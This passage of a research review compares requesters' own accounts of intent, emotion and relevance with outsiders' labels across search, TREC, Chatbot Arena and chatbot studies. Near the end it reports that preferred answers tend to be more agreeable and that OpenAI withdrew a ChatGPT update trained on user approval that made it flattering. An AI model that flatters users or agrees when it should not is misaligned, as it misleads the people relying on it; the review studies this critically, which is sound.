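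The advice may conflict because the academics had each worked through three practice queries and were labelling for colleagues, whereas the T-Online users were ordinary visitors answering a pop-up. Someone can know what they want without knowing whether it counts as "transactional". Broder had run into this problem in his own pop-up survey of 3,190 AltaVista users, where he could not find a simple question that separated transactional from informational queries. From the tick-boxes he could establish only that at least 24% were transactional. After reading 200 queries together with the users' own descriptions of what they were seeking, he estimated 36%. It seems better to have requesters explain what they want in ordinary words and someone trained in the categories assign them than to ask either to do both.

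### Intended and perceived sarcasm

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users explained in full sentences why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it to say the same thing plainly. A trained linguist then rejected tweets whose explanations were unclear or unconvincing. Of the 1,236 tweets submitted as sarcastic, 777 passed this and the other quality checks.

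One tweet thanks a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. According to the person who posted it, the writer had accused them of lying about having to catch a flight straight afterwards. An outsider who reads only the tweet might detect the sarcasm but couldn't know what it was about.

Oprea and Magdy had three readers label each tweet in a test set and took the majority label, to find out how often outsiders correctly judged whether the writer was being sarcastic. The readers were of the same gender and from the same country, because earlier work had found that both affect how people understand sarcasm.

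| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they thought were sarcastic were not. The majority of readers agreed with the tweets' authors (κ works out at about 0.51) more than individual readers agreed with one another (κ was 0.36 to 0.39).

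Validity need not fall below reliability, then, once researchers pool several labels, since a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. But if the authors' labels were all correct and the readers' mistakes were unrelated, pooling should have done better still. The square-root rule for three pooled readers, using their average agreement of 0.37, gives approximately:

√(3 × 0.37 / (1 + 2 × 0.37)) ≈ 0.80

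The gap between 0.80 and 0.51 suggests that several readers often misread a tweet in the same way. Some of the contributors' own labels may also have been wrong. Every contributor had to supply a sarcastic tweet, so people who rarely use sarcasm had a reason to stretch the definition. Some of the tweets were years old.

A hashtag such as #sarcasm is the writer's own label, added closer to the moment of writing. In an older dataset, annotators had judged tweets after researchers removed such tags. Oprea and Magdy found that the annotators had labelled 58% of the originally tagged tweets as not sarcastic. Some of those tweets may only have been about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", but it seems unlikely that most were. People may also add the tag because they expect readers to miss the sarcasm without it.

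The sarcasm detectors of the time did far worse than the readers at predicting the writers' own labels. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.364, compared with 0.616 for the readers, although the same model had scored 0.874 on a dataset labelled by hashtag. These were small networks by current standards, so the result is little evidence of what today's models could do, but it does show how much a score can depend on who supplied the labels.

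### Felt and perceived emotion

If outsiders misread people because their backgrounds differ, choosing more similar outsiders should help. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* tested this with 729 social media posts from 123 people, who had labelled their own posts using 27 emotions and "neutral". Six annotators then labelled each post. Three matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

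Annotators who resembled the author did slightly better than those who did not, with F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.28 averaged over the emotions. The models scored 0.40, mainly because they detected more of the emotions that authors had reported. When they named an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than the similar annotators. The models also had the advantage of a majority vote among five, compared with three people in each group. Giving the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

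Even the best of these scores is low, and some of the posts help to explain why. One author labelled the post "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." with love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess excitement at a new pet, but would be unlikely to guess optimism. Some authors also labelled posts as neutral although the wording was plainly emotional.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) studied conversations that were closer to requests for help. In it, 179 people tried to resolve invented customer-service problems with an apparent chatbot whose replies were secretly written by a person. Each participant later labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same 838 messages. Krippendorff's α, a measure related to κ that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets of labels, was 0.61 among the outsiders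 but averaged 0.21 between the outsiders and the participants.

Outsiders can agree closely with each other but not with the participants. They agreed almost perfectly on gratitude (Fleiss' κ = 0.96), presumably because customers tend to write "thank you". But among messages that either an outsider or the participant labelled as grateful, both used the label in only 28% of cases, and only the outsider did in 56%. People thank customer-service staff out of politeness, and may feel little gratitude. Outsiders also missed most of the fear, relief and admiration that participants reported.

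The label "desire" is particularly relevant to intent. In 91% of the cases where either the participant or the outsider used it, only the outsider did. A customer who writes that they want a refund is expressing a desire in the ordinary sense, but might well call their emotional state neutral. Much of this disagreement may therefore be about what the label covers, as it probably was with "transactional" in the T-Online survey. The participants were also acting out problems they did not have, and most were between 18 and 26, so their reports may differ from those of customers with real money at stake.

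Outsiders listening to speech can use the speaker's voice as well as the words, but this does not always help. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' and outsiders' ratings in two existing collections of recordings. The ratings covered valence (how negative or positive the speaker felt) and activation (how calm or excited). The study measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which works like an ordinary correlation but also penalises ratings that are consistently too high or too low.

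In the first collection, MuSE, people spoke without acting and rated their feelings after each monologue. Their ratings' agreement with outsiders' ratings was −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence. In the second, IEMOCAP, people acted out conversations and rated themselves after watching the recordings, and agreement rose to 0.56 and 0.78. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the ratings probably explains the difference. If so, the higher figures may not mean that the outsiders understood the speakers any better. Speakers who watch a recording of themselves have the same evidence as an outsider, and may partly be judging how they came across. Acting could also have raised agreement, since its purpose is to make a feeling visible.

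Models trained on outsiders' labels showed the same gap. On MuSE, a speech model's activation predictions agreed with outsiders' ratings at 0.48 but with the speakers' own ratings at only 0.03. On valence, the best model reached 0.34 with the speakers, about the same as the 0.35 for human outsiders when the researchers averaged their ratings over each monologue.

The models did much better when speakers were talking about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score each passage from 1 to 5 for personal significance. Agreement between the model's valence ratings and the speakers' own was 0.8 on the MuSE passages that scored 5 and close to zero on those that scored 1 or 2. The same model judged both significance and emotion, so it may have given high significance scores to passages in which the feeling was already easy to read.

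### What outsiders can tell from a request

Outsiders judge intent best when the requester had to put it into words. A search engine can't find much unless the query names a topic, and someone looking for a restaurant in another city usually has to name the city. Topic and location sensitivity were the two dimensions on which the outsiders in Verberne's study agreed moderately well with the searchers. Even so, searchers marked only 36 of the 72 queries that contained a place name as highly location-sensitive.

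People have less need to state their purpose, or how specific an answer they want, because they already know. Outsiders' agreement with searchers was 0.09 on purpose and 0.05 on specificity. Outsiders also have trouble identifying feelings unless the writer names them, and even explicit words can mislead, as the polite thanks in the customer-service chats show. Pooling labels or choosing outsiders who resemble the requester can reduce the disagreement, but neither can recover what the requester left out.

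Most outsiders who know some Python could say what the programmer's pasted error was about, and she would agree with them. But the search studies give little reason to trust their labels for purpose, such as whether she wanted a fix or an explanation. None of these studies tested real requests to a language model, and the gap may well be smaller for a long prompt that explains its background. A bare error message is more like "photosynthesis". Researchers who ask outsiders to label both the topic and the purpose of such prompts should expect the purpose labels to be less accurate, even if the annotators agree with each other equally well on both.

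## Studies in which requesters and outsiders judge the same results

A researcher can also show people two results for the same request and ask which one serves it better, without naming the intent. The programmer who pasted the Python error might see a corrected line of code next to an explanation of where the empty value came from. She and an outsider each pick one, and the researcher checks whether their choices match. Neither has to decide whether the request counts as "transactional", a question that may have confused many of the T-Online searchers.

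However, the choice depends on the quality of the results as well as the requester's intent. If the programmer picks the explanation, she may have wanted an explanation, or she may have wanted a fix and noticed that the corrected line was wrong. Her choice shows which result served her better, which may be all the maker of a search engine or chatbot needs to know. But it can't be used as ground truth for a model that has to say what she wanted.

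### Searchers judging results for their own queries

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, ran six comparisons of this kind on Google's search results. Over 19 weeks, they asked a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to contribute queries from their own Google search histories that they had made for personal reasons. Each assessor could give one query at each of seven points in that period, and together they contributed 23,530. The paper calls the person who supplied a query its owner.

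In each experiment, assessors saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side. They had to pick the side they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query", or say they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other people from the same pool. The screen did not show assessors which queries were their own, so they could recognise them only from memory.

The researchers also had a correct answer to check judgments against, which the studies of query labels lacked. In five of the six experiments, they deliberately made one set of results worse, assuming that Google's ranking is on average better than any reshuffling of it. They could then compare how often owners and outsiders picked the better set, without assuming that the owner must be right. The last two columns of the table give the smallest number of assessors needed to establish which set was better.

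| Experiment | Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Non-owners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's result 1, then 12–20 | Result 1, then 42–50 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Top ten | Two of results 2–5 swapped with two of results 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Top ten | Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Result 1, then 12–20 | The same, with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
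| 5 | Top ten | Top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better set, −1 for the worse one and 0 for no preference. Owners averaged higher in all five experiments, by 0.003 to 0.049. The difference was statistically significant only in experiments 1, 2 and 5.

Owners gained their advantage in different ways in experiments 1 and 5. In experiment 1, they chose the worse set about as often as the others did but said "no preference" less often. In experiment 5, they chose the worse set less often. One query in experiment 5, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", had the word "Mastercard" removed, and the person who typed it would know best whether that word mattered.

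An owner with an unusual need could rightly prefer the set that is worse for most people, and would lose a point for it. This should have lowered the owners' scores, yet they still scored higher. But they had already seen Google's results for their own queries, and in experiments 2, 3 and 5 the better set was Google's actual top ten, so they might have recognised it. The researchers designed experiment 1 to rule this out by using results from beyond the first page for every position but the first, and owners still did significantly better. Experiment 3 also counts against recognition as the explanation, because owners had no significant advantage even though two unfamiliar results near the top should have been easy to spot.

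Experiment 6 tested a real change to Google's algorithm that affected 4,420 of the queries. Nobody knew which version was better. In earlier tests, outside assessors had judged the change fairly negatively, while live traffic data looked much more neutral. In the new experiment, non-owners were again negative and owners were close to neutral, a significant difference. If Google had relied on outsiders alone, it might have rejected a change that its users didn't mind. The paper doesn't describe the change, so readers can't check this result, but it is the only one of the six with a real decision at stake.

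### How many judges a comparison needs

The numbers in the table come from the formula for a 95% confidence interval, the range of averages that are reasonably compatible with the data:

mean score ± C / √n, where C = 1.96 × the standard deviation of the scores

Here n is the number of assessors. The experiment establishes that the better set is better when the whole interval lies above zero, which requires:

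n > C² / (mean score)²

Because the formula squares the mean score, a small gain in accuracy can greatly reduce the number of assessors needed when the two sets are hard to tell apart. This example sets C to 1 for simplicity, as the researchers do in one illustration, and assumes that owners score 0.04 higher than non-owners. If the non-owners average 0.05, the study needs about 400 non-owners or 123 owners. If they average 0.35, it needs about eight non-owners or seven owners.

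In experiment 2, using owners would cut the number of assessors needed by 41%, from 322 to 191, but in experiment 3 it would save nothing. All these figures are minimums. A new study of that size would reach significance only about half the time, because its average is as likely to fall below the expected value as above it. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly twice as many assessors of either kind, so the percentage saved would stay the same.

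This saving must be weighed against a study that is harder to run. A search company cannot trace the people behind a random sample of logged queries, so it has to recruit assessors first and ask them for queries. Some assessors then drop out, leaving their queries without an owner to judge them. In the six experiments, the researchers could use only 39% to 55% of the queries, because the rest lacked an answer from either the owner or any of the five others.

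Volunteered queries also differ from ordinary ones. The researchers told assessors not to include anything highly personal, since other people would see it. Spelling errors were about half as common as in a random sample of Google's US queries. The researchers suggest that people who mistype a query often retype it correctly right away, then later choose the corrected version from their history. Outsiders may well have the most trouble with private or badly worded queries. If so, the study understates how much owners know that others don't.

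### Why rankings can survive disagreement

The main evidence that asking requesters isn't worth the effort comes from TREC, a series of workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where research groups test search systems on a shared set of topics and documents. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examines how much the test results depend on who judges which documents are relevant. The person who wrote each topic judged the documents for it, and two other assessors then judged a sample of them again.

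The outsiders and the topics' authors disagreed a great deal. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which reanalyses the same data, estimates that the topic's author had rejected more than half of the documents each outsider called relevant. Overlap, the number of documents that both people called relevant divided by the number that at least one did, was 0.42 for one outsider and 0.49 for the other. These figures overstate agreement because the sample included most of the documents that the author had called relevant but few of the others. The estimates for the full set of documents are about 0.30 and 0.35.

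The ranking of the search systems hardly moved. NIST reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.938 between rankings based on different sets of judgements. Kendall's τ takes every pair of systems and compares the order of the two in both rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 0.938 means that only about 3% of pairs of systems switched order. Voorhees argues in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that disagreement matters only if it changes the systems' relative scores, because the purpose of such a test is to compare systems.

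A little algebra shows how judges can disagree so often and still produce the same ranking. Suppose that a share r of a system's results are relevant by the requester's standard. An outsider wrongly rejects a share m of the relevant results and wrongly accepts a share f of the irrelevant ones. The system's measured score is then:

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f = f + r(1 − m − f)

Suppose an outsider rejects 30% of the results the requester considers relevant and accepts 10% of those the requester considers irrelevant. A system with 60% relevant results then scores 46%, and one with 50% scores 40%. The outsider has misjudged about a fifth of the results and shrunk the gap from 10 percentage points to 6. The better system still stays ahead as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100% and are the same for both systems, and the test has enough topics for chance errors to average out.

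The argument fails when the outsiders' errors depend on the system being judged. Suppose one chatbot always explains a pasted error message and another always supplies corrected code. Of 100 people who paste an error message, 60 want the explanation and 40 want the code, but every outsider thinks that 80 want the code. The first chatbot gives 60 people what they want and the second gives 40, yet the outsiders score them 20 and 80. A second group of outsiders would produce the same wrong ranking, so a researcher who compared the two groups would not detect the mistake.

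Voorhees's experiment is better than that, since one of her three judges had written the topic. If the outsiders had shared a misreading that favoured some systems, their rankings should have differed from those of the topic's author. But the TREC outsiders had a written description of what the author was looking for, while Chouldechova and Mease's had only the query. The author had also written the topic for a test and may not have needed the information. The experiment compared whole systems, some of which performed very differently. A search company often has to judge a smaller change, like the single inserted result in experiment 4, where the average score was so low that it took well over a thousand judges to detect any difference.

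In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) separated the effect of writing the topic from that of expertise. Their "gold" judges were experts in the task who had also written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't, and "bronze" judges were not experts and hadn't written the topics. Agreement between the groups was low, but gold judges agreed more with silver than with bronze, so expertise accounted for part of the difference. They also found small but consistent differences in both the scores and the rankings of systems. Such differences are a concern because, unlike random errors, they don't tend to cancel out. They concluded that bronze judges may be able to replace gold judges if used with some caution, but that gold judges are preferable.

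Newer search systems may be more sensitive to the choice of judge. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment with 43 queries from the logs of Microsoft's Bing. This time the judges had no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics, two per query, rejudged some of the results that TREC's assessors had graded on a four-point scale. Their agreement with the TREC assessors was only 0.11 to 0.19 on Cohen's κ, and it rose to about 0.3 when the researchers reduced the scale to relevant or not.

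The judges sometimes imagined quite different people behind the same query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge pictured a patient's sibling who was worried about the future. The other pictured someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and this judge rejected nearly every document.

The ranking was still stable, with τ between 0.88 and 0.90. But systems built on language models, or trained to imitate them, moved more than others, and some fell significantly. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same judgements may have fitted some systems to one group's opinions. None of their judges had written the queries, so the experiment can't show whose ranking the searchers would have endorsed.

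### When outsiders know what the requester wanted

In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) gave outsiders much more information about each search. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two searches they had recently done or were about to do. One search had a definite answer, such as the year the original Vienna State Opera House was completed, and the other was open-ended, such as what led to the 2008 recession. In an average of about 86 words, they explained why they wanted to know and what would make a document relevant. Each person then judged 15 documents for each of their own searches and for four of other people's.

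For 16 of the searches, the requester and five outsiders all judged the results. An outsider agreed with the requester on 79% of documents (84% for searches with a definite answer and 75% for open-ended ones). Fleiss' κ was 0.53 among the outsiders alone and 0.55 with the requesters included, so the requesters agreed with the outsiders about as much as the outsiders agreed with each other, unlike the searchers in Verberne's study of query labels. A written account of the need seems to make up for most of what outsiders lack.

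Some of the gap remained. The majority vote of the five outsiders agreed with the requester on 79% of documents, no better than a single outsider. If each outsider had agreed with the requester 79% of the time and their disagreements had been unrelated, the majority would have agreed about 93% of the time. So outsiders tended to differ from the requester on the same documents.

The requesters may have caused some of these differences. In interviews, some said they considered whether a document told them anything new, which an outsider couldn't know. One wondered whether to judge as "me and knowing what I was looking for" or by the written description. Those who judged by the description would have agreed more with outsiders, but might have been less faithful to what they had wanted.

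Outsiders also found the work harder. They took longer per word, reopened the description more than three times as often, and were less confident, averaging 5.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.3 for requesters. But outsiders who knew more about a topic did not agree with the requester significantly more often. If the programmer had written 86 words about her error, including what would count as a useful answer, a stranger with modest Python skills could probably have judged the replies quite well.

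### Prompt writers and outside raters

The best-known collection of judgements by people who wrote the prompts comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

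*Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared the site's votes with outsiders' judgments. For each of two weaker models, the site's researchers randomly sampled 160 votes comparing it with GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models. Two graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without seeing the votes. The researchers asked the students to check facts carefully with a search engine, and the students spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

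| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voter and expert 1 | Voter and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is plausible, particularly for prompts with a factual answer. But the experts were outsiders, and nobody asked the voters for their reasons. If the programmer had voted for an explanation because she wanted one, and both experts had preferred working code, the check would have counted her vote as a mistake. The voters can't all have been careless, because in the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons one expert agreed with them more often than with the other expert.

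The experts also chose GPT-4-Turbo more often than the voters did. They preferred it to Llama-2-13B in 89.4% and 86.9% of cases, compared with 81.2% for the voters. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 82.5% and 89.4%, compared with 76.3%. If GPT-4-Turbo counts as the side known to be better on average, the outsiders picked the better side more often here, which is the opposite of the Google result.

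Effort is the most likely reason. Google's owners and non-owners came from the same pool and did the same task, whereas the Arena experts were told to check facts and the voters did not have to. A fair test of whether writing the prompt helps would give the voters the same instructions and the same few minutes as the experts. It would also require people with a real need, and the researchers expected most of the site's users to be hobbyists and researchers trying out models. The voters, the two experts and GPT-4 acting as a judge all favoured GPT-4-Turbo by a wide margin, so the choice of judge would not have changed the ranking.

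*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that the ranking of models changed depending on who rated them. Its four models predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, but few other studies have collected ratings from both users and outsiders. In one task, 39 crowd workers corrected model-written summaries and rated how helpful the model was. Separate crowd workers then rated a sample of the original summaries.

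The editors found TextDavinci the most helpful, rating it 4.2 out of 5, and changed its summaries least. They rated the smaller TextBabbage 3.4 and changed its summaries most. The outsiders judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the source document, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's, and rated TextBabbage's very slightly higher for relevance. TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the original, which is a safe way to stay consistent but apparently gave the editors more work.

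The two groups were answering different questions, so neither was necessarily wrong. An outsider may check a summary's consistency perfectly and still not learn whether it helped. But the editors didn't need the summaries for their own purposes, so the study compares people who used a result with people who read it, which is not quite the same as comparing requesters with outsiders.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests a limit on how well outsiders can predict a person's choice, since the person might not repeat it. Participants compared pairs of answers and chose the one they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The sample is small and some pairs were close, but the result makes the Arena experts' 73% to 83% agreement with voters look fairly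 good.

### When requesters misjudge what they got

Requesters can also be sure of their ratings and still be wrong about the result. Lee and colleagues had people solve crosswords, which have correct answers, with a model's help. People found TextDavinci the most helpful of the four models on every puzzle, but on one puzzle, people using it filled in significantly fewer correct letters. The researchers suspect that fluent, confident misinformation seemed helpful.

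What people have heard about a model can also affect how they rate it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, assigned each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first saw a page introducing their model. The page described the actual model for a third of them, a better model for another third and a weaker one for the rest. They then used the model to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

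People who had read about a better model began with higher opinions. Using the model narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the model, not the description. The researchers then looked at what predicted the change in each person's opinion, using one questionnaire about usefulness and ease of use and another about intelligence. The figures are standardised, so 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor went with a rise of half a standard deviation in opinion.

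| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither figure for quality is statistically significant. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, however. The same person reported both their opinion and whether the model had met their expectations, so a generally good or bad mood would link the two. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' at only 0.30, about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other. The standard correction for noisy measurements suggests that GPT-5's scores would correlate at about 0.55 with the quality that human raters have in common:

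0.301 / √0.298 ≈ 0.55

The measured 0.11 could then stand for a true value of about 0.20. Expectations would still matter more.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data such as Chatbot Arena's partly measure expectations. Their experiment is weaker evidence about Arena than about ordinary product ratings, because Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. They point out that hiding names works only if people can't recognise a model from its answers. Their participants also did tasks the researchers had set, and someone who urgently needs a working program may pay closer attention to the result.

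Hiding the name doesn't remove any effect of flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and other collections in which people had preferred one answer. Three language models graded the answers for agreeableness, and all three rated the preferred answers more agreeable in every collection. Depending on the grader, 31% to 42% of answers were judged to have agreed with the user when they shouldn't have, and all three graders judged this more common among the preferred answers. These judgements of when an answer shouldn't have agreed are themselves outsiders' labels. The more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

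In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on such approval, through a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. The small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, the outsiders in this case, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, a problem that the users' ratings had not revealed.

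A thumbs-up therefore doesn't prove that a reply did what the requester wanted. The programmer might approve of a clear, confident, but wrong explanation of why her function returned nothing, when the real cause was a change to the database. She still knows best what she wanted to find out, but someone who can run the code and query the database can better judge whether the reply answered her question. A study could ask her to state her goal in her own words and have a competent outsider check the reply against it, much as the outsiders in Sheffield judged documents against the requester's written description.

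## Studies of how requesters' own accounts change

Checking a reply against the programmer's stated goal works only if she states it reliably, and her account may depend on when someone asks. In the earlier example, she originally wanted to know what had changed, but a week after receiving a corrected line, she told a researcher that she had wanted a fix.

The requester may have forgotten what she wanted, or remembered it and described it badly. Her goal may have changed because she stopped caring about the cause once the corrected line made the program run. Or she may never have chosen between a fix and an explanation, and gave whatever answer seemed sensible when someone asked.

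If a requester's account changes because she forgot what she meant, her later account is wrong and the researcher should have asked sooner. If her goal changed, both accounts are right, but about different moments. If she never had a definite goal, neither account is a sound ground truth, and a model that asked her what she wanted would have done better than one that guessed.

### Telling the explanations apart

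A researcher can't tell from two conflicting accounts alone which explanation is right, but could find out by asking a few more questions. For example, the programmer could write down what she wants before sending the message, and the researcher could ask her again a few minutes later, before she has seen a reply. If her answer changes, the reply can't be the cause, and forgetting is unlikely to be. If she describes her goal in the same words but ticks a different box on a form, the form probably caused the difference. If her description changes too, she probably had no settled goal.

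After the requester reads the reply, the researcher can ask her what she wants now and what she wanted when she sent the message. If she says she wanted an explanation then but wants a fix now, and her note matches what she says she wanted then, her goal has changed. If she says she wanted a fix all along, but her note records that she wanted an explanation, she has misremembered, whether or not her goal has also changed.

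*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of what people can report about their own minds, describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays opposing their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards its position. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, these participants reported their new opinion instead. The control group recalled their earlier opinions accurately. A requester whose goal has changed might similarly believe that it hasn't, so asking "Did you change your mind?" isn't enough.

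Researchers can also randomly give half the requesters an explanation and the other half a corrected line of code. Ordinary forgetting should affect both groups equally, so if the people who received code are more likely to say they had wanted code, the reply must have changed either their goal or their memory of it. Some requesters should skip the written note, since writing it could make an undecided person decide.

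### Students who chose an intention before each chat

Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, collected requesters' accounts of their intent before the first prompt. Computer science students at two universities spent four months building a web application with help from a GPT-4 chatbot. At the start of each conversation, they chose one of seven intentions, such as generating code, debugging or asking about a programming language, or wrote their own.

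The researchers randomly assigned each project team to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version was plain GPT-4. The "context" version passed the chosen intention to the model, and the "proactive" version suggested follow-up questions and better prompts. Of the 93 students who started, 64 remained in this part of the analysis after the researchers removed those who used the chatbot very little or far more than everyone else.

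Two of the paper's authors then read 45 conversations from each version, spread over the four months. They labeled each prompt with the intention that fit it best and compared that label with the student's choice. The table shows the share of conversations with each kind of mismatch. The first row combines the three versions, and the rows for intentions omit a few rare choices.

| | Conversations | Opening prompt did not match | At least one prompt did not match | More than half did not match |
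|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 135 | 25.9% | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Control version | 45 | 26.7% | 62.2% | 35.6% |
| Context version | 45 | 28.9% | 68.9% | 37.8% |
| Proactive version | 45 | 22.2% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| Student chose code generation | 52 | 36.5% | 75.0% | 46.2% |
| Student chose debugging | 37 | 10.8% | 48.6% | 10.8% |
| Student chose language question | 28 | 14.3% | 46.4% | 25.0% |
| Student chose code comprehension | 7 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 42.9% |
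| Student chose test generation | 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The paper's text gives 85.7% as the share of code generation conversations with a mismatch, but its table lists that figure for code comprehension.

In 35 of the 135 conversations, the opening prompt did not match the chosen intention. These students had not yet seen a reply, so a reply can't have changed their goal. Of the other 100 conversations, 52 (38.5% of the full sample) matched throughout and 48 departed from the intention later. When a conversation had a mismatch, it typically appeared by the second prompt, right after the first answer.

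This pattern would appear if requesters changed their goals after seeing the answer, but also if they kept the same goal and took several steps to reach it. For example, a student who wants a working login page may ask for the code and then ask how the framework stores passwords. The second prompt is a language question, although the student still wants the login page. Language questions were the most common label for prompts that did not match, at 46%.

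Outsiders also judged every mismatch, since nobody asked the students what they had meant by a prompt. The paper doesn't report how often its two annotators agreed. In *SWE-chat*, two annotators who also chose among seven programming intents disagreed on 24% of prompts. The 26% mismatch on opening prompts is close to that rate, so it is weak evidence that the students didn't know what they wanted.

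Wittig and colleagues suspect that early-career developers struggle to decide in advance what they want from a model. The difference between debugging and code generation somewhat supports this. Someone with an error on the screen knows they are debugging, while "code generation" is a natural choice for someone who only knows they need to make progress. But debugging prompts may simply be easier for an outsider to recognise, particularly if they contain an error message.

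The study's rules probably added to the later mismatches. Students could not change their chosen intention during a conversation, and the researchers expected them to start a new conversation if their intention changed. The new conversation would not have included the earlier messages, so students had a good reason to continue the old one.

The version of the chatbot may also have affected which intention students chose. Students with the control version chose "language question" for 99 of their 323 conversations, while those with the context version accounted for only 3% of the 148 times anyone chose it. The teams had the same project, so their needs should have been fairly similar, although with only 25 teams, chance differences could be large. In the context version, the choice affected the model's replies, so students may have learned to pick whichever intention produced the most useful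 ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because students with the proactive version also chose "language question" much less often than the control group. A label that changes what the system does is partly an instruction, so researchers should be careful about treating it as a plain report of intent.

### When to ask

Asking people what they want before they make a request keeps the reply from influencing their answer. It also makes them commit to a goal they might otherwise have worked out along the way, and Wittig's study shows that one label for a whole conversation can quickly go out of date. Asking again with every prompt, which Wittig and colleagues suggest as one way to improve their system, would record changes as they happen. Psychologists go further with think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking while they work. Both methods rely less on memory, but they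 interrupt people and may make them more deliberate than usual.

In *Exploring the relationships between search intentions and query reformulations*, Rha, Mitsui and colleagues had 24 people each search for information for two journalism tasks. After each search, participants watched a video replay and said what they had intended in each query segment and whether they had achieved it. A replay lets people finish the task before they describe their intentions. It also gives a separate account of each step, so a searcher who begins by looking for background and ends by checking a name can report both.

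The replay helps people remember, but it also shows them what happened next. A searcher who sees herself open a map may conclude that she wanted a location, as an outsider would from the same video. As with the speakers who rated their emotions after watching themselves, close agreement between searchers and outsiders might then overstate how well the outsiders understood the request.

Longer delays could have a similar effect. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations of their own behaviour to become more stereotypical over time, because people fill gaps in memory with common-sense theories. If accounts of goals change in the same way, a programmer who has forgotten a particular error will probably report what people usually want when they paste errors. Her reported intent would then move towards the apparent intent, and outside annotators would seem more accurate without understanding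 any better what she had wanted. The academics in Verberne's study labelled queries from the previous 48 hours, which is probably recent enough to avoid the worst of this effect, though perhaps not for searches made in passing.

### How often people repeat a judgment

Few researchers have asked the same person twice what a request meant, so most evidence on self-agreement comes from judgments of results. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, found unplanned repeat judgments in TREC data. TREC's document collections contain near-identical copies, such as newswire stories that an agency sent out twice, and assessors had often judged both copies for the same topic.

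When an assessor had called at least one copy in a pair relevant, the two copies received contradictory judgments 15% to 19% of the time, depending on the collection. With three grades of relevance instead of two, the figure reached 24% in one collection. Many of these assessors had probably written the topics themselves.

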